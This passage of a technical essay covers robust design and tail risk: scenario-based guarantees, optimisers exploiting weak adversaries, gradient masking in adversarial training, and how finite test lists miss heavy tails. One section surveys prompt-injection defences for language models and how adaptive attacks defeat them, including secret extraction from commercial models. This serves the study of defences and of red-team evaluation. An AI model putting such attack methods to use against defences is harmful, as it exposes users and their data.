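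Designers have a good reason to accept that loss. *Local Violation Certification for Linear Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) proves that reliably detecting a violation rate of ν takes on the order of 1/ν independent samples. For ten design variables, β of one in a million and a violation rate of one in a million, the scenario formula requires about 48 million simulations. An adversary might find such a failure in a few thousand, but how much its list of failures proves depends on how good the adversary is at finding them and whether the design has been optimised to defeat it.

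Pick-to-Learn is a compromise that lets a designer train on hard cases and still get a guarantee, provided the cases come from a pool of random examples fixed in advance. As *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) describes it, the designer tests the current model on the whole pool, adds the worst example to a short training list, retrains the model on that list, and repeats until the model handles everything left in the pool. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) derives the guarantee from the length of the final list, and a shorter list gives a stronger guarantee. But a failure too rare to appear in the pool can't get onto the list.

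### When the design problem is not convex

Many design problems are not convex. A power plant is either on or off, so a blend of two schedules may not be a valid schedule. Averaging the weights of two good neural networks usually gives a bad one. Without convexity, the number of scenarios that shape the solution may be unrelated to d. *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) mentions an extreme case in which every scenario shapes the solution, and says that researchers long considered the approach inapplicable to non-convex problems.

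Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) extended the theory with a bound that the designer calculates after solving the problem. It depends on the design's *complexity*, which is the length of the shortest sub-list of scenarios that would have produced the same design. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues, 2026) restates the bound. For N = 4,764 and β of one in a million, it gives a maximum violation rate of about 0.5 per cent if the complexity is 3, 0.8 per cent if it is 10 and 3.5 per cent if it is 100. If every scenario were needed to produce the design, the bound would be 100 per cent.

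Gallo and colleagues explain that this version applies to the optimal design, which the designer may not be able to find, and that finding the complexity can mean removing scenarios one at a time and solving the whole problem again. The designer also can't work out beforehand how many scenarios will be enough. *A Scenario Approach to the Robustness of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems* (2025) gives related bounds for problems with an inner worst-case search. They cover both local and global solutions, but the global bound is more conservative.

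Gallo and colleagues avoid these difficulties when uncertainty only shifts the limits a design must respect. For example, a schedule may have to meet an uncertain demand in each of 24 hours. For each hour, only the scenario with the highest demand can matter, so at most 24 scenarios shape the set of acceptable schedules, however complicated the scheduling problem is. The guarantee then covers any acceptable schedule, optimal or not, and the designer can choose N in advance. On a scheduling problem with real Spanish demand data, the shortcut greatly reduced the computing needed and made the bound only slightly more cautious. The shortcut would not cover line outages in general, because an outage changes both the limits and how power from each plant flows through the grid.

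### How often and how badly

A bound on the probability of a violation also doesn't limit its size. If the next flood has a 1 in 100 chance of overtopping the sea wall, it could do so by a centimetre or by ten metres.

The NASA wing shows that failures can become more severe as they become rarer. After the first round of repairs, the overall failure rate fell from 1.6 to 0.38 per cent. Flutter failures alone fell from 0.92 to 0.37 per cent of cases, but the average amount by which they broke the limit rose from 0.011 to 0.088. A designer who looked only at the failure rate would have seen a clear improvement, even though the expected flutter violation (frequency times average size) roughly tripled.

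The scenario approach can partly deal with this. A designer can set requirements at a higher cost threshold, or use the method in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (2026), which extends the guarantees to properties other than those imposed during the design. The bound for each threshold limits how often costs exceed it, but not how far they exceed the highest one, and with a heavy tail most of the risk may come from costs above that threshold.

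### Risk across many training samples

Even if every design's tail risk is measured correctly, a procedure that produces many designs can be riskier than those measurements suggest. In *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?*, Besbes and Rieger (2026) study this by calculating CVaR jointly over the random training sample that led to a decision and the random outcome that followed.

Their smallest example has two actions. One always costs 1. The other costs nothing three quarters of the time and 2 otherwise. In the worst half of cases, both cost 1 on average, so they have the same CVaR and both are optimal. Now suppose that a decision-maker sees one past outcome of the risky action, takes the safe action if that outcome was bad and otherwise takes the risky one. Over many repetitions, the cost is 0 in nine sixteenths of cases, 1 in four sixteenths and 2 in three sixteenths. The worst half now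 averages

$$\frac{3 \times 2 + 4 \times 1 + 1 \times 0}{8} = 1.25.$$

Besbes and Rieger call the extra 0.25 the *sample-risk premium*. It arises because the worst half of the risky action's cases includes some with zero cost. When the cases from both actions are pooled, the safe action's costs of 1 replace most of those zeros in the worst half. The premium disappears if risk is measured as average cost. It differs from the optimiser's curse because it comes from comparing true risks and involves no over-optimistic estimate.

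In Besbes and Rieger's numerical examples, which include a stock-ordering problem, the premium makes up about 74 to 97 per cent of the extra risk compared with a decision-maker who knows the true distribution. A company that builds a separate controller from each customer's data would see the premium in its pooled losses, even if it had measured each controller's own CVaR correctly.

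## How an optimiser exploits a weak or outdated adversary

The optimiser's curse comes from luck, and more random tests reduce it. But an optimiser can also change a design so that one particular adversary stops finding failures that still exist. The design then does about as well on a fresh list of tests from that adversary as on the original list, so selection error (R₂ − R₁) is close to zero. The problem appears as coverage error (R₃ − R₂), even though the optimiser caused it, and only a different kind of test can reveal it.

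### Leaning into the wind

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) describes a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary pushes it with wind from the north or the south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to push back at every step. When the wind stops, the robot keeps leaning north and may fall over.

With some invented costs, this becomes a small game between a designer and an adversary:

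| Way of walking | Wind from the north | Wind from the south |
|---|---|---|
| Lean north | 1 | 10 |
| Lean south | 10 | 1 |
| Walk carefully | 4 | 4 |

Walking carefully has the best worst case, 4. But a designer who prepares for one known wind will choose a lean, which costs only 1. In general,

$$\max_y \min_x J(x, y) \;\le\; \min_x \max_y J(x, y),$$

and here the two sides are 1 and 4. On the left, the adversary commits first and the designer responds. On the right, the designer commits first, as anyone who deploys a finished design has to. A designer who optimises against a fixed adversary solves the problem on the left, but the finished design faces the one on the right.

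Alternating between search and repair may not fix this. Against a north wind, the best repair is to lean north. The adversary then switches to a south wind, the next repair is to lean south, and the cycle repeats. After every repair, the reported loss is 1 but the true worst-case loss is 10. The loop never reaches the careful walk, because it is never the best response to a single wind. Vinitsky and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeated best responses cycled in a version of rock, paper, scissors.

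This game has no *pure equilibrium*, which would be a design and a disturbance where neither side could gain by changing its choice alone. It does have an equilibrium in which the adversary mixes its choices. If the wind comes from the north between a third and two thirds of the time, walking carefully has the lowest average loss.

Adding noise to a single adversary doesn't usually produce such a mixture. Robotics researchers often draw each push on the robot from a bell curve. Vinitsky and colleagues explain that the robot can counteract pushes from a narrow curve, while pushes from a wide one cancel out on average, so the robot doesn't prepare for a strong, steady push from one side. They found that new adversaries could easily exploit robots trained against a single adversary, so they propose training against several. They also warn that a high score in training may only mean that the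 adversary was weak.

### Repairs make the list out of date

An adversary can find a design's main weakness and still be of little use once the designer has repaired it. Suppose that each of a grid's 20 lines is out in 5 per cent of draws, independently of the others, and that a schedule fails whenever line 7 is out. The adversary lists ten outage patterns that cause failures, all with line 7 out. The designer reroutes the power, and the new schedule fails whenever line 12 is out instead. There is a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) that line 12 is working in all ten listed patterns, in which case the new schedule passes every test but still fails in 5 per cent of draws.

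If line 12 is out in one of the ten patterns, the optimiser can try another line. On average, about 11 of the other 19 lines are working in all ten patterns, so a repair can move the weakness to one of them, where the patterns won't expose it.

Dawson and Fan's algorithm limits this problem by searching for new failures after every repair. In RADIUM, Dawson and colleagues also score the new failures against the whole set of candidate designs instead of only the current best.

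Old failures are still useful for checking whether an earlier weakness has come back. In the wind game, a designer who keeps the old wind on the list when adding a new one has both winds after two rounds. Either lean then has an average loss of 5.5, compared with 4 for the careful walk, so the cycle stops.

### Single-step attacks on image classifiers

Researchers on image classifiers have documented this kind of exploitation for a decade. An *adversarial example* is an image with changes too small for a person to notice that make a classifier give the wrong answer. *Adversarial training* generates such images throughout training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the goal as

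$$\min_x \; \mathbb{E}_u\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(x, u + \delta)\Big],$$

where x is the network's weights, u is an image and δ is a change that alters no pixel by more than ε.

Solving the inner maximisation exactly is impractical, so early work approximated it with a single step. The *fast gradient sign method* calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the cost, then moves every pixel by ε in that direction:

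$$\delta = \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_u J(x, u)\big).$$

This gives the true worst case if the loss changes linearly with the pixel values. A multi-step attack takes smaller steps and recalculates the direction after each one.

The attack is weak because the direction of its single step depends on the weights, which training controls. Training can make the loss low for every small change, as intended, or it can reshape the loss around each image so that the step goes the wrong way. Take an image with one pixel, let the change δ run from −1 to 1, and let the loss be 3 − δ + 4δ³. At δ = 0 the loss slopes downwards to the right, so the attack moves left to δ = −1, where the loss is 0. This makes the image easier to classify than the original, which has a loss of 3. The worst case is at δ = 1, where the loss is 6.

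A multi-step attack that starts at zero also goes left in this example and stops at a cost of about 3.2. Starting from a random point, it finds the true worst case about 36 per cent of the time, or about 99 per cent of the time with ten random starts.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One classified 76.6 per cent of unaltered images correctly and 88.7 per cent of attacked ones. The attack used the correct label to decide how to change each image, and the network learned to read the label from the change. The paper calls this *label leaking*. This version of the problem is easy to spot, because an attack that improves accuracy is clearly defective.

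Kurakin and colleagues removed the leak by switching to a single-step attack that doesn't use the correct label. With pixel changes of up to 16 levels out of 255, single-step training then raised accuracy against that attack from 29.5 to 73.9 per cent. Accuracy against a multi-step version of the same attack rose from 0.7 to 1.5 per cent, and accuracy against another multi-step attack fell from 25.9 to 23.2 per cent.

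In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) measured how closely the direction of a single-step attack agreed with that of a multi-step attack, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The agreement was 0.13 for a standard network and 0.02 for one trained against single-step attacks. This is an example of *gradient masking*, in which the slope near an image is no longer a useful guide to the images that fool the network.

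Much of the trained network's apparent robustness came from weakening the attacks computed on it. An attack is normally most effective when computed on the network it targets, but single-step attacks computed on the trained network caused it to make 26.6 per cent errors, while those copied across from an undefended network caused 36.3 per cent. Attacks computed on the trained network were also weaker against an undefended network than those computed on its standard counterpart, causing 31.1 per cent errors compared with 39.2 per cent.

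The collapse can also be sudden. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, saw accuracy against multi-step attacks drop abruptly to 0 per cent and named this *catastrophic overfitting*. The drop occurred on the training images, so having too few of them cannot explain it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, report a final accuracy of 0.00 per cent for single-step training and 50.48 per cent for training with ten steps. Starting the single step from a random point helps with small pixel changes, but they found that it doesn't solve the problem for larger ones.

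Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked a network's collapse during training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Within 100 batches of training images, accuracy against a ten-step attack fell from 44 to 11 per cent, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73 to 80 per cent. Testing with a three-step attack did not reveal the collapse, because accuracy against that attack rose to 86 per cent.

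Pan also moved the weights in a straight line from a running average, which was still robust, to the collapsed network. Along this line, the training loss stayed within 7.5 per cent of its usual level, but the network's robustness fell by about 70 to 77 per cent. Training therefore had almost no signal to bring the weights back.

### What image researchers do now

According to *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), multi-step training is now the standard method. Single-step training is still used because it needs less computation, and newer versions add terms that penalise curvature in the network's loss around each image. On CIFAR-10, the best of these reach about 50 per cent accuracy under strong attack after roughly 2,600 to 2,900 seconds of training, while the best multi-step method reaches 50.5 per cent after about 7,000 seconds.

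Some of the methods that use less compute are still unstable. One averaged 32 per cent accuracy over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25 points. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) found that single-step training was mostly stable when used to adapt an existing network with moderate pixel changes, but collapsed when used to train a network from scratch.

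Testing has changed as well. Pan and Yao keep the version of each network that does best against a ten-step attack, then run the final test with AutoAttack, a collection of different attacks. The final test matters because multi-step attacks can also overstate a network's robustness. One method scored 51.5 per cent against a 50-step attack but 38.3 per cent under AutoAttack.

Training can also include checks against a stronger adversary. Pan tests the network against a ten-step attack after each pass through the data and resets the weights to their running average if accuracy drops too far. This prevented every collapse in an improved single-step method that otherwise collapsed in half its CIFAR-10 runs. It doesn't work for the original single-step method, whose running average drifts along with the weights. The fix also works only while the ten-step attack still finds the failures.

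### Static and adaptive tests of language models

Language models face a similar problem with *prompt injection*, in which someone plants text in a web page, email or document to redirect a model that reads it. A *static test* of a defence uses attacks fixed beforehand, while an *adaptive test* searches for attacks on the finished defence. In an adaptive test the attacker therefore moves second, as on the right-hand side of the minimax inequality.

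Defences that pass static tests often fail adaptive ones. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises two large evaluations. In one, adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against all eight published prompt-injection defences. In the other, they succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against twelve published defences.

*SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of training the same model, Qwen3.6-27B. Meta-SecAlign, the previous leading method, trains on pairs of whole answers, one that ignores the injection and one that obeys it. The second method uses reinforcement learning with one score for each answer. The third, SecOPD, scores each token (a word or part of a word) by how likely the original model would be to write it without the injection. The strongest adaptive test trains a separate attacking model against each defence.

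| Defence | Static attacks that succeed | Basic adaptive | Strongest adaptive | Average score on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.0% | 97.9% | 88.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 5.5% | 94.0% | 88.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 15.0% | 2.3% | 61.2% | 83.1% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 0.2% | 9.0% | 88.1% |

The basic adaptive test is more misleading than the static one because it makes Meta-SecAlign look about five times safer. The label "adaptive" is therefore a poor guide to a test's strength.

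The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the static rate counts a success if any of six attacks works, while the strongest adaptive rate allows ten attempts. If attempts were independent, going from six to ten would raise Meta-SecAlign's static rate from 28.9 per cent to only about 43 per cent, which is too small a change to explain its result.

SecOPD's result also shows that a defence can improve without training against a stronger adversary. All three methods learned from the same 19,000 examples, and SecOPD's injections were mostly simple. Its advantage seems to come from more precise feedback. Peng and colleagues say future attacks may still break it.

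*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averages the success rates of the most successful attack against each of several defences. On Qwen3-4B, the average rose from 21.7 per cent for static attacks to 41.8 per cent for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 points. However, the static tests covered 420 cases, and the adaptive tests covered only 40 of these, chosen because they were vulnerable, so some of the increase may come from testing cases that were easier to attack.

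Static tests can rank defences in the wrong order. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B to match either its outputs with and without an injection, or its internal activity just before it answers. Static attacks succeeded 4.4 per cent of the time against the model trained to match outputs and 29.6 per cent against the one trained to match internal activity. Under adaptive attack, the order reversed, with rates of 57.4 and 37.0 per cent respectively. The static and adaptive figures come from different benchmarks, which may account for part of the reversal.

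A low static success rate may also be unrelated to the defence. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that its static attack succeeded only 0.3 per cent of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any defence added to that model would look nearly perfect. Its adaptive attacks restored substantial success rates against most defences, but in a few cases they did worse than the static attack, partly because *AutoDojo* required them to differ from the attacks they started from. Careful testers therefore report both static and adaptive success rates.

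### Is an adaptive attacker too strong a test?

One could object that few real attackers will train a model to defeat one particular defence. *RAISED* (2026), which presents another defence against prompt injection, limits its claims to static attacks because an adaptive attacker has an extra capability and tests "a distinct question". This limit is reasonable if readers know about it. *RAISED* also tried an adaptive attack, but the attacking model got no useful signal to learn from, and the paper rightly does not count the failed attack as evidence of robustness. An adaptive test needs some proof that the attacker works, such as the 97.9 per cent success rate against the undefended model in Peng and colleagues' tests.

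Image research shows the risk of assuming a weak attacker. Kurakin and colleagues found that multi-step attacks computed on one network often failed on another, and suggested that this gave some protection against attackers who couldn't see the target network's weights. Tramèr and colleagues then showed that such attackers could do better with single-step attacks computed on an undefended network.

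Attackers don't necessarily need a language model's weights either. The strongest attack in the SecOPD tests learned only from the defended model's replies. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker extracted every secret from three commercial models with their default safety settings, and two of them leaked everything within ten rounds. The only defence that held was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The attacker's prompts couldn't change what that code did, though many harmful actions are harder to recognise than a leaked secret.

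The number of attempts also matters. SecOPD's 9.0 per cent is the share of cases in which at least one of ten attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed in 61 per cent of cases. The real figure is probably lower, because every attempt may fail in some cases, but an attacker who can easily retry more than ten times should succeed in more than 9.0 per cent of cases.

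An adaptive test represents the real risk when someone benefits from a failure, can see whether an attempt worked and can try again. It is especially relevant if the attacker can practise on a downloaded copy of the model, because the defender can't count or block those attempts. A successful attack can also spread, so one skilled attacker may be enough. If each attempt takes substantial resources or is quickly detected, an adaptive test with a limited number of attempts is more realistic.

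Natural variation is the better test when the disturbance doesn't depend on the design. Wind, for example, doesn't change direction because a robot leans north. If it comes from the north 99 per cent of the time, leaning north has an average loss of 1.09, compared with 4 for walking carefully, so walking carefully, the minimax choice, is needlessly cautious. A search for failures is still useful because it can find the south wind before the robot meets it, but the designer also needs to know how often that wind blows and how much damage it does. Leaning north has the lower average loss as long as the loss in a south wind is below 301.

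## Why a finite list underrepresents a heavy tail

To weigh a rare south wind against a common north wind, a designer needs to know how often the rare wind blows and how much damage it does. A short list of disturbances can give poor estimates of both, even if the designer draws it at random and nobody optimises a design against it. How poor the estimates are depends on the tail of the damage distribution.

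Engineers use "long tail" for two different problems. A sea wall fails in only one way, when water comes over the top, but the worst flood may be many times higher than any on record. A power grid may have 100,000 different outage patterns, each of which almost never occurs but causes a similar blackout when it does.

### Light and heavy tails

Take a fixed design x and write Z for its cost J(x, Y) under a random disturbance. The *survival function* S(t) = Pr(Z > t) is the chance that the cost exceeds t. The cost has a *heavy tail* if

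$$e^{\lambda t} S(t) \to \infty \text{ as } t \to \infty, \text{ for every } \lambda > 0,$$

and a *light tail* otherwise. An exponential law has S(t) = e^(−λt) for some λ, so the definition means that extreme costs become rare more slowly than under any exponential law. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use this definition, as does *Extremal dependence of random scale constructions* (2018).

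Many heavy tails follow a power law,

$$S(t) = L(t)\,t^{-\alpha},$$

where L(t) changes so slowly that doubling t eventually has almost no effect on it. The exponent α is the *tail index*, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. In the simplest case, the *Pareto law* with a minimum of 1, L(t) is always 1. With α = 1.5, doubling t cuts S(t) to 35 per cent of its previous value, wherever t starts. Under an exponential law, doubling t squares S(t), so a chance of 1 per cent falls to 0.01 per cent.

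Papers define these terms differently. *Extreme proxies for causal identification* (2026) points out that the lognormal distribution, whose logarithm follows a bell curve, has a heavy tail but does not follow a power law. It therefore has no tail index. Some authors count only power laws as heavy-tailed. *Testing Tail Weight of a Distribution Via Hazard Rate* (2020) describes a definition that requires infinite variance. A power law has infinite variance if α is below 2, and its mean is also infinite if α is below 1. In *Data-Driven Sequential Sampling for Tail Risk Mitigation* (2025), Ahn and Kim call 1/α the "tail index", so a larger index there means a heavier tail.

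### What 100 draws leave out

Suppose that costs follow the Pareto law with α = 1.5 and a minimum of 1, which has a mean of 3. On average, one draw in 100 exceeds 21.5, so the largest of 100 draws is typically near 22. The share of the mean that comes from costs above a level t is

$$\frac{1}{3}\int_t^\infty z \cdot 1.5\,z^{-2.5}\,dz = t^{-1/2},$$

which is 22 per cent for t = 21.5. For an exponential law with a mean of 1, the corresponding level is ln 100, or 4.6, and the share is (1 + t)e^(−t), or about 6 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of draws, taking the typical largest cost to be the level that one draw in n exceeds.

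| Draws (n) | Pareto: typical largest cost | Pareto: share of the mean beyond it | Exponential: typical largest cost | Exponential: share of the mean beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6 | 46% | 2.3 | 33% |
| 100 | 22 | 22% | 4.6 | 5.6% |
| 10,000 | 464 | 4.6% | 9.2 | 0.10% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1.0% | 13.8 | 0.0015% |

Going from 100 draws to a million multiplies the typical largest cost by about 460 under the Pareto law and by 3 under the exponential law. Under the Pareto law, halving the share of expected cost that lies beyond the largest draw takes eight times as many draws. Raising the exponential law's mean to 3, to match the Pareto law's, would triple its costs but leave its shares unchanged.

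The laws also differ in how far a record-breaking cost exceeds the old record. If flood heights followed the exponential law, floods that overtopped a sea wall would exceed its height by an average of 1 unit, however high the wall. Under the Pareto law, they would exceed it by an average of twice the wall's height.

This makes CVaR hard to measure. At β = 0.99, the true CVaR is 65 for the Pareto law and 5.6 for the exponential law. In a list of 100 draws, the worst 1 per cent is a single draw, so the CVaR calculated from the list is the largest cost in it. For the Pareto law, the median of this estimate is 28, and 82 per cent of lists give a value below 65. For the exponential law, the median is 5.0, much closer to the true value.

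When costs are heavy-tailed, a large total usually comes from one extreme cost rather than several moderate ones. If two independent costs from this Pareto law add up to 100, the smaller one is below 10 about 95 per cent of the time. For two independent exponential costs with the same total, the figure is 20 per cent. Adding more moderate failures to a list therefore doesn't make up for a missing extreme one.

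If a design is fixed before a random list is drawn, its average loss on the list is an unbiased estimate of the true mean, but on any single list the estimate is usually too low. In large samples from this Pareto law, the average falls below the true mean about two times in three. The remaining samples overestimate the mean, occasionally by a lot, which offsets the underestimates. A formula that Van Parys and Zwart quote implies that the average of 100 draws is more than double the true mean roughly 2 per cent of the time, nearly always because one draw exceeds about 300.

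### Many failures that are each rare

A list can also fall short because there are too many kinds of failure. The *missing mass* of a sample is the total probability of all the kinds that it doesn't contain. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on estimating it at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). The *Good–Turing estimate* only requires counting the kinds that appear exactly once:

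$$\text{missing mass} \approx \frac{\text{number of kinds seen once}}{n}.$$

Suppose an operator has logged 50 failures, and 20 of them are each of a kind seen only once. The estimate is 20/50, so about 40 per cent of the next failures will be of kinds not in the log.

To see why this works, take each logged failure in turn and imagine that it arrived last. It would have been a new kind if none of the other 49 failures matched it, which is true of 20 out of 50. The algebra is just as short. If kind j makes up a share pⱼ of all failures, the expected value of the estimate is

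$$\sum_j p_j (1-p_j)^{n-1},$$

which is exactly the expected missing mass after n − 1 failures. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the worst-case mean squared error is about 0.61/n. For 50 failures, that means a typical error of at most about 11 percentage points, however many kinds exist.

The estimate implies that about 40 per cent of the original failure rate would remain even if the designer fixed every kind of failure in the log and the repairs caused no new ones. A design that failed in 1 per cent of cases would still fail in about 0.4 per cent.

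The estimate doesn't measure severity, so the missing kinds may be milder or much worse than the logged ones. It also depends on how finely the operator divides failures into kinds, because merging similar ones usually leaves fewer that appear only once. Most importantly, the failures must be independent draws from the failure distribution. If an adversary returns ten variations on one failure and the operator counts them as a single kind, the estimate is zero even if other kinds of failure are possible.

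An extreme case is a design with 100,000 kinds of failure, each with a probability of 1 in 10 million, so that it fails in 1 per cent of cases. The first 50 failures in a random log would almost certainly all differ, giving an estimated missing mass of 100 per cent. After 10,000 logged failures, the true missing mass would still be about 90 per cent. Reducing it to 50 per cent would take about 69,000 logged failures, or 6.9 million cases in operation.

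If the total failure rate is also low, random tests may find nothing. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a model giving a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 10,000 has a 95 per cent chance of passing a test of 520 independent prompts.

Similar tests provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Kaur notes that many test prompts are variations on the same template. If each template supplies ten prompts and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much evidence as 274 independent ones. As with the scenario approach, a clean result applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts.

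### Why searching for severe failures leaves gaps

Adversarial search looks for the failures that random draws miss, so it seems to solve this problem. It does find failures faster than random testing. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested software that keeps a simulated humanoid robot standing. In the median case, random testing needed about 110,000 attempts to produce one fall. An adversary that had learned from earlier, less reliable versions of the software needed 33.

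A search that finds no failures can also be strong evidence that a model is acceptable. Kaur gives the hypothetical example of a search that finds a failure in 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If it finds none in a new model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. It would take about 4,400 random prompts without a failure to give equally strong evidence that a model fails on 1 prompt in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. But the tester has to know the search's success rate for both dangerous and acceptable models, and if the two rates are equal, the search provides no evidence.

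Covering the tail is a different task from finding one failure, and Corso and colleagues treat estimating the total probability of failure as a separate problem. Uesato and colleagues show that the fastest way to find one failure is to repeatedly test the single starting condition most likely to produce one, but an adversary that did this would never find any other weakness. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) notes that practical search methods also tend to converge on one failure, such as the most extreme or the most likely.

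Suppose a design has one failure with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and 100,000 others with a probability of 1 in 10 million each, all equally severe. The 100,000 have a combined probability of 1 per cent, ten times that of the single failure. But if an adversary scores disturbances by severity plus the logarithm of probability, the single failure scores ln 10,000, or 9.2, higher than each of the others, so a perfect search returns it every time. Repairing it lowers the failure rate only from 1.1 to 1.0 per cent.

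Further rounds of search and repair would then remove the other failures, each with a probability of 1 in 10 million, one at a time. If many of the failures had a common cause, one repair could fix thousands of them, and progress would be much faster. Whether search can cover the tail therefore depends on how the failures are related, which a list of the worst ones doesn't show.

Reweighting the results of a search may not expose the gap. *Importance sampling* makes failures more common in testing, then weights each one according to how likely it really is. In the same example, suppose the search makes 99 per cent of tests land on the single failure and 1 per cent on the others. Each test in the first group then counts for about 0.001 and each of the rest counts for 1, so the average over many tests is the correct 1.1 per cent. But in about 60 per cent of runs of 50 tests, every test would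 hit the single failure. Each of those runs would give an estimate of 0.1 per cent, with no variation between its tests to suggest that anything was missing.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes the same danger in language models. Training a model to produce a rare output more often can make it rely on a few easily found ways of producing that output, so batches of samples may miss the others. *HOLMES* (2026) reports false convergence in failure estimates for designs with hundreds of random parameters. One method's estimate looked stable while its relative error was 99.9 per cent.

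The search may also find no failures to reweight. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that importance sampling is at least as hard as the adversary's search problem. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that such methods often estimated the probability of the rarest outputs as zero because they never found a text that triggered those outputs.

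Better coverage is possible but takes more attempts. In the humanoid tests, Uesato and colleagues needed about 15,000 attempts to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95 per cent confidence, compared with 510,000 for random testing. Even 15,000 is several hundred times the 33 attempts it took to find one fall.

Dawson and Fan's sampler spreads its list over more failures than a search for the worst one, but it has no distribution to sample from if the cost has a heavy tail. Its weights, p(y)e^(J(x, y)), add up to the average of e^Z, which is infinite in that case, so the sampler would drift towards ever more severe disturbances. Capping the cost makes the average finite, but multiplying the cost by 0.1, or by any other positive number, doesn't, because a heavy tail makes the average of e^(λZ) infinite for every λ > 0.

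### Telling whether a tail is heavy

No finite sample can prove that a tail is heavy, because the definition concerns costs larger than any in the sample. The variance of a sample, for example, is always finite. What a designer can do is assume a power law and estimate its index. The usual method, the *Hill estimator*, takes the k largest costs and compares them with the next largest:

$$\frac{1}{\hat\alpha} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{z_{(i)}}{z_{(k+1)}},$$

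where z₍₁₎ is the largest cost, z₍₂₎ the second largest, and so on.

Even if the power law is exact, 1/α̂ has a standard error of about 1/√k of its value. With 100 costs and k = 10, that is 32 per cent. If the true index is 1.5, estimates of 1.14 and 2.19 are each one standard error away. A cost that passes a high threshold has a 7 per cent chance of exceeding ten times that threshold if the index is 1.14, but a 0.6 per cent chance if it is 2.19. Only the lower estimate implies infinite variance.

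A larger k reduces this error but introduces another. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) explains that the power law may hold only beyond some point, so a large k can bring in costs that don't follow it. The tail of a lognormal cost never becomes a power law. If the cost's logarithm has a standard deviation of 1.5, its survival function falls like a power law with an index of about 1.8 near the 1-in-100 level, but about 3.3 near the 1-in-a-million level. A sample of a few hundred costs could therefore suggest infinite variance when the true variance is finite.

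In a rare worked example, Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores from *reward models*, which rate a language model's answers during training, had heavy tails. For one model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the evidence was ambiguous. The scores had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but the Hill estimate fluctuated as k changed. On 16,000 texts written by a chatbot, the scores looked roughly normal and the estimate never stabilised. They concluded that the scores were consistent with light tails, although a heavy tail would have made their theoretical warning more pressing.

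Ahn and Kim assume heavy tails and build a power law into their method. They write that safety-critical events in systems such as self-driving cars are widely recognised as heavy-tailed, and cite one earlier work for this. They may be right about many systems, but the assumption needs checking for each one.

Bounded costs, such as those in Dawson and Fan's drone task, are never strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. This looser usage is reasonable, because a cap may barely change how much a short list misses. If no Pareto cost can exceed 10,000, the share of the mean that comes from costs above the typical largest of 100 draws falls only from 22 to 21 per cent. With a cap of 100, it is still 16 per cent.

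Even an accurate tail index doesn't measure risk by itself. Ahn and Kim prove that, among designs whose losses follow power laws, the one with the lightest tail has the lowest CVaR and the lowest chance of a large loss, provided the comparison goes far enough into the tail. It may have to go very far. Suppose one design has Pareto losses with α = 1.5 and a minimum of 1, and another has α = 1.2 and a minimum of 0.01. The second has the heavier tail, but it is less likely to exceed any given loss between 1 and 100 million.

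The index also describes the losses under one design, so an estimate made before a repair may be wrong afterwards, even if the disturbances stay the same.

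## How optimisation can produce a heavy tail, and what risk aversion changes

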